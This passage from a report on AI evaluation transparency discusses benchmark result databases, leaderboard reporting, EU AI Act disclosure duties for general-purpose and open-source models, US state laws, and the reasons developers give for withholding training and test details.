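Automatic collection produces far more records. In May 2026, Every Eval Ever held over 200,000 results. About 71% came from a single source, the research-paper site alphaXiv, and another 12% from Hugging Face. (The audit used a smaller collection, so these shares may not apply to it.) Collecting published results also preserves work that would be expensive to repeat. Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning every test in the database on a mid-priced model would cost:

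230,000 tests × $0.96 = $220,800

This assumes 1,000 short questions per test and about 20 tokens per answer. Reasoning models and agents generate far more tokens, so the real cost would be much higher.

Exporting the record directly from the testing software works better than extracting it from a published table, which can't supply settings the tester never wrote down. The converter for Inspect, a testing program from the UK AI Security Institute, copies the sampling settings, prompt template, tools, limits and retry rules from the log. If Heron Labs tested its model with Inspect, it could publish most of its scaffold settings with little extra work. But the testing software has no information about how the model was trained, so only Heron Labs could supply the entries on data and rewards.

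There is only modest evidence so far that outsiders are adopting the Every Eval Ever format. Contributors to Drupal, an open-source web publishing system, have proposed using it as the basis for their own test results. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* also promotes the format, but IBM helped create it. Both examples show interest in storing results, but neither shows developers disclosing more when they release a model.

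The EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations* invites developers to submit their results to Every Eval Ever and copy them to Hugging Face, where the scores appear on the model's page. The chance to display good scores there might persuade some developers to fill in the record. They have no such reason to submit disappointing scores, so a collection of voluntary results would tend to look too favourable.

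Leaderboards can apply more pressure because they can refuse an entry. SWE-bench Verified already collects submissions in a public repository, with information about each agent's tools. It could also require a log exported in a standard format, which would be easier to check than a form and less prone to careless errors. Readers would learn a lot about training if developers also had to report how many of the benchmark's questions were in the training data and whether they used the benchmark's grader as a verifier. The leaderboard couldn't confirm the answers, but a partial-prompt test or a former employee could expose a developer who gave false ones.

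Conference checklists have a narrower reach, because a conference can require one from researchers who want to publish a paper but not from a company that announces a model in a blog post. A tick beside "we report all settings" is also less useful than the settings themselves. Still, McCaslin and colleagues cite reproducibility checklists in machine learning and reporting guidelines for clinical trials as precedents that improved their fields.

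A repository is better placed to reach open releases, because developers must upload the weights somewhere. Reuel and colleagues are working to integrate Evaluation Cards with Hugging Face. If the upload page had fields for a test log, the overlap with each benchmark and the verifiers used in training, and publicly showed which were left blank, readers would at least know that the developer had seen them. A blank would then be much better evidence that the developer chose not to disclose than an empty field in a database that someone else filled in.

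## What do laws require of open releases, and what may developers keep back?

Filling in a repository's documentation form is voluntary, but regulators can fine developers who leave out information the law requires. The European Union's AI Act is the main law that makes developers document how they built a general-purpose model. Its rules for such models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers give most of the information to officials and business customers, not to the public, and many open-source developers don't have to prepare that part.

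### The four duties in the EU AI Act

The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives a rule of thumb for recognising a general-purpose model. It took more than 10²³ operations to train, and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. If Heron Labs trained Heron-30B on 5 trillion tokens, the model would pass the compute threshold easily:

6 × 30 billion parameters × 5 trillion tokens = 9 × 10²³ operations

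The law's official text, in the European Commission's *Article 53*, gives developers of such models four duties. They must keep technical documentation and show it to the Commission's AI Office or national authorities on request. They must give companies that build the model into their own products enough information to understand what it can and cannot do. They must have a policy for obeying EU copyright law, including detecting and respecting notices from rights holders who forbid mining of their works. And they must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training.

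A free and open-source release can be exempt from the duties to authorities and downstream developers. To qualify, the release must have a licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the developer must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and how to use it. A licence that forbade commercial use would presumably not qualify. BDO's *Navigating the AI Act* adds that developers outside the EU who qualify need not appoint a representative there.

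| Duty | Most models | Free and open-source, no systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation for authorities | Yes | No | Yes, with evaluation results |
| Information for downstream developers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notice to the Commission, and safety and security measures | No | No | Yes |

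An open-weight model with a permissive licence can qualify for the exemption even if its developer discloses no training data, training code, compute or benchmark settings. BDO explains the exemption as a way to encourage research and innovation, on the view that open-source models ensure transparency. That view is reasonable for architecture, but the released files don't reveal the training method, so it is a poor reason to excuse a developer from documenting that method.

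Models with systemic risk, the most capable ones, whose failure or misuse could cause large-scale harm, get no exemption. This is presumably because publishing the weights does not reduce that harm and makes the model impossible to recall. Article 51 of the Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ training operations, although a developer can contest this. Kimi K2's pretraining used about 3 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold. Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so it would exceed the threshold with about 16 trillion training tokens, slightly more than the 15.5 trillion used for Kimi K2. The exemption is therefore likely to matter more for small and medium-sized open models than for those with the top benchmark scores.

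### What officials and customers learn from the Model Documentation Form

Developers can show that they meet their duties by signing a voluntary Code of Practice. Its transparency chapter, which Oliver and Bommasani (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter*, introduce as three commitments, comes with a form to fill in. These are the entries in the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* that come closest to what a reader of benchmark scores needs:

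| Subject | What the developer records | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | General description, about 20 words | AI Office, national authorities, downstream developers |
| Number of parameters | Total to two significant figures | AI Office; the others get a range, such as 15 to 50 billion |
| Maximum input | Size for each type of input | AI Office, downstream developers |
| Training method | Stages, techniques, main choices and "what the model is designed to optimise for", about 400 words | AI Office, national authorities |
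| Types of data source | Tick boxes, such as web crawling, user data and synthetic data | All three |
| Data collection | How the developer obtained and selected the data, about 300 words | AI Office, national authorities |
| Data processing | Cleaning and similar steps, about 300 words | All three |
| Amount of data | Two significant figures | AI Office; national authorities get one figure |
| Training compute | Two significant figures, with the method of measurement | AI Office; national authorities get the order of magnitude |
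| Required software | What a customer needs to run the model, about 100 words | Downstream developers |

The public sees none of this unless the developer chooses to publish it. Officials must request it, state their legal basis and purpose, and ask only for what they strictly need. For Kimi K2, the AI Office could learn that pretraining took 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations, while a national authority would see only the order of magnitude, 10²⁴.

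The form shows customers which software the model needs, but has no entry for the test scaffold, the software that surrounded the model during a benchmark. *Annex XII*, the legal list behind this part of the form, covers how the model can interact with outside hardware or software. A developer could satisfy that requirement by describing the model's tool-calling format.

The form hardly covers rewards either. Its sample answer describes a model post-trained "on a dataset of human preferences for 10 epochs". Heron Labs could match that level of detail by writing that it used reinforcement learning to reward correct code and accurate answers. It would not have to name the verifier or measure its error rate.

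Benchmark results are missing too, although Article 53 includes "the results of its evaluation" in every model's technical documentation. The detailed list, reproduced in Prighter's *Annex XI*, requires evaluation strategies and results only for models with systemic risk. For those models, it also requires a description, where applicable, of how software components fit together. An official could use this requirement to ask about a scaffold, but its wording covers the system's architecture, not test conditions.

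The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 organisations that have signed the whole code, including Anthropic, Google, IBM, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, all major developers of open-weight models, are not on the list. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Developers who haven't signed must prove compliance in some other way, so they may never fill in this form.

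The Commission could close some of these gaps without a new law. Article 53 lets it amend both annexes as technology develops, and it could plausibly add a verifier's error rates or the limits on an agent's attempt. But developers would still give this information only to officials and customers, and exempt open-source developers would not have to provide it.

### What the public learns about training data

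The summary of training content is the only document every developer must publish, even for open-source models. It must appear on the developer's website and wherever the model is available, including repositories such as Hugging Face. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the summary's contents, which cover all training stages from pretraining to fine-tuning.

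Some entries would help a reader worried about contamination. Developers must give the latest month in which they collected data and name any commercially available models that generated synthetic data for them. They must also list the top 10% of internet domains by volume of content scraped. Small companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. If a contest website is on the list, a reader has good reason to distrust scores on that site's problems.

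Other entries are too coarse for this purpose. Developers report the size of their text data as one of three ranges, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. The European Commission decided not to require the exact mix of sources. For licensed data, developers need only confirm that they have it and say whether it is text, images or something else. The domain list also leaves out ready-made public collections, so a developer that took all its web text from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, would name the archive but list no domains.

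Small collections are the most likely to disappear from view. Developers must name a public dataset only if it exceeds 3% of all the public data of that type used in training. Suppose Heron Labs used 4 trillion tokens of public text. The threshold would be:

4 trillion × 0.03 = 120 billion tokens

A set of 50,000 contest problems with solutions, at 1,000 tokens each, contains 50 million tokens. Heron Labs would not have to name it unless it were 2,400 times larger, yet it could contain an entire benchmark. Reinforcement learning datasets are usually like this. A summary of Olmo 3's data could have met the rule without revealing the ZebraLogic leak.

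The template covers reinforcement learning only as a source of data. Developers list feedback from another AI model under synthetic data and examples written by people under other sources. They don't have to describe the verifier, and the template doesn't cover decontamination or overlap with benchmarks. It omits these because the summary is meant to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, and they need to know about sources such as newspapers rather than whether the data included 100 test questions.

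*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports a search in January 2026 that found only four summaries, for SmolLM3, Apertus, Bielik and Bria 3.2, and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. The search found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before August 2025, but several of these companies had released newer models.

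Blankvoort and colleagues scored the five documents on 242 points. Apertus scored highest, with 92.9% for transparency and 97.1% for usefulness, and Phi-4 scored lowest, with 33.3% and 24.5%. The Phi-4 document answered a question about public data by stating that Microsoft follows the laws on personal information.

A model can score high for transparency without telling the reader much. Bria 3.2 scored 87.0%, but its developer used only licensed data, and the template requires very little information about such data. Bielik, a modified version of a Mistral model, scored 88.0%. Developers who modify an existing model have to describe only the data they added and link to the original model's summary, but Mistral had not published one. Anyone checking whether test questions had leaked into Bielik's training data would therefore have known about only the last part of its training.

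### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained powers to demand documents, examine models, order changes and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Gao's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026) notes that the Commission can also have a model withdrawn from the market, and describes three new channels for reporting violations, for the public, whistleblowers and downstream developers. A company that built a product on Heron-30B could use the channel for downstream developers if it thought the documentation was inadequate.

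The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). They went to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The questions on copyright were for developers who had not published the training summary or had ignored informal enquiries, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The office also asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside testers and monitoring. The technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, did not name the companies.

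These requests should produce more summaries, but probably not more detailed ones. The AI Office can check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly, but it does not check whether particular works were in the data. Its capacity is also limited. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began.

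The EU has since amended other parts of the Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems. The official text of Article 53, consolidated to 27 July 2026, shows no changes to the four duties. Copyright law may change sooner. The Commission held a consultation on the use of protected works in AI until 3 November, according to The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026).

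### State laws in the US

California's AB 2013 is the closest US equivalent of the EU's training summary. Since January 2026, anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians, free or paid, has had to post a high-level description of its training data. The description must cover the sources or owners of the datasets, the approximate number of data points, any copyrighted or personal material, the collection dates, the cleaning methods and the use of synthetic data. The law has no general exemption for open-source models, so it covers open-weight developers too. Like the EU's template, it doesn't require developers to disclose the mix of sources or the overlap with benchmarks. xAI sued California in December 2025, arguing that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets.

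California's SB 53 mainly concerns catastrophic risks. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments and report serious incidents. Making a model available for others to copy or modify counts as deploying it, so open-weight models are not exempt. However, few of them are likely to reach the compute threshold. Kimi K3 would have needed about 160 trillion tokens to reach it in pretraining alone.

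New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 also mainly concern safety frameworks and incidents. Disclosures under such laws may describe how a company tests for dangerous abilities, but they are unlikely to include the step limit used to get a coding score.

### Which facts do the reasons for secrecy cover?

Developers can give several good reasons for withholding information, but each reason covers only certain facts. This table shows what each could justify keeping back in an open-weight release:

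| Reason | Architecture | Training data | Scaffold | Reward signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Little, once the files are public | Exact mix, filters, terms of licences | Source code, private prompts | Problem sets, grader code |
| Copyright suits | Nothing | Names of sources, though this defeats a purpose of the law | Almost nothing | Sources of problems and answers |
| Privacy | Nothing | Users' messages, medical records | Logs of work for real people | Ratings and conversations that identify people |
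| Misuse | Little beyond what the weights allow | Dangerous material and directions to it | Techniques that bring out dangerous abilities | Graders for dangerous tasks |
| Imitation by rivals | Unpublished experiments behind the design | Data that was expensive to collect | Features that set a product apart | Reward recipes that work well |

Information counts as a trade secret under EU law only if it is secret, it is valuable because it is secret, and its owner has tried to protect it. The number of layers in Kimi K3 cannot qualify, since anyone can read it in the configuration file. The mix of its training data might qualify, as the European Commission accepted the trade secret argument for data mixes and for the precise way developers select their data. But a cutoff date, a count of leaked questions or the token limit in a test would hardly help a competitor.

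Copyright suits give developers a strong motive to keep quiet about their training data, as a case before the EU's Court of Justice shows. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google over its Gemini chatbot, and the Hungarian court asked whether training on press articles infringes the publisher's rights. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026), delivered on 3 November, concludes that the questions about training were hypothetical because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained on Like Company's articles. The opinion does not bind the Court. If the Court agrees, a publisher without evidence that its articles were used may not get an answer about its rights, and the developer usually holds that evidence.

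This is a reason for a developer to want secrecy, but a weak reason for anyone else to accept it, since the EU requires the training-data summary partly so that copyright holders can enforce their rights. It also has little bearing on benchmark reporting, because a developer could report that 100 of 500 test questions were in its training data without saying where it found them. That figure might help a claimant only in unusual cases, such as when the benchmark consists of copyrighted exam papers.

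Privacy is the best reason for not releasing a dataset. Hospital records and chatbot conversations can identify people even with the names removed. Privacy doesn't justify withholding totals, because reporting that 100 test questions also appear in the training data identifies nobody. It rarely justifies withholding test logs either, since most benchmark tasks are artificial or come from public projects. If Heron Labs tested its agent on customers' private code, it could withhold those logs and still publish the test settings.

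The risk of misuse from publishing a scaffold or grader depends on the task being tested. A scaffold that helps a model plan a cyberattack is dangerous to publish, especially if the model is open-weight, because an attacker can download the weights and run them with the scaffold. The grader for such a task is also sensitive, since someone could use it as a verifier to train the model further. These concerns don't apply to a scaffold or grader for repairing calendar software. Even for dangerous tasks, a developer can usually state the number of attempts and the time limit without explaining the technique.

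Competition is a broader reason for withholding information than trade secrecy, because rivals can also imitate things that are not legally secret. It is strongest for training problems and reward recipes, and weaker for a scaffold the developer already distributes as a product. It doesn't justify withholding measurements such as a verifier's error rates.

No reason in the table applies to the sampling settings, limits on each attempt, number of failures or cost of an ordinary coding test. A developer that leaves these out more likely didn't think to include them, or omitted them because they would make the score less impressive.

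### Telling only a regulator or an auditor

Developers can also show sensitive information to a regulator or auditor who must keep it confidential. The AI Act takes this approach for technical documentation, and its duty of confidentiality explicitly protects trade secrets. The approach works well when a regulator has to decide whether a developer has obeyed the law. For example, an official can compare the stated compute with the threshold for systemic risk, and the public can benefit from that check without seeing the exact figure.

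The Model Documentation Form is much less useful for interpreting scores. Suppose Heron Labs gives the AI Office a complete and honest form. The office has no benchmark table to compare it with, no list of leaked questions, and no error rates for the verifier. A customer who wants to know whether Heron-30B's 62% reflects programming skill learns only that the company has complied with the law, which it could do whether the model was good or bad. If the model qualifies for the open-source exemption, Heron Labs may not have to prepare the form.

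An auditor hired to check a particular score could tell the public far more without revealing the training data. For the earlier mathematics test, the auditor could report searching every training stage for all 500 questions, finding 100 of them, and measuring a score of 60% on the other 400. The auditor would also disclose the search method and who paid for the audit. Readers could then correct the published 67%. They couldn't do this if the auditor said only that the developer's decontamination was "adequate", because they wouldn't know what the auditor had looked for.

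Readers would still have to trust the auditor's search. A later researcher with a better method could try it on the private data only if the developer had kept the data and gave permission.
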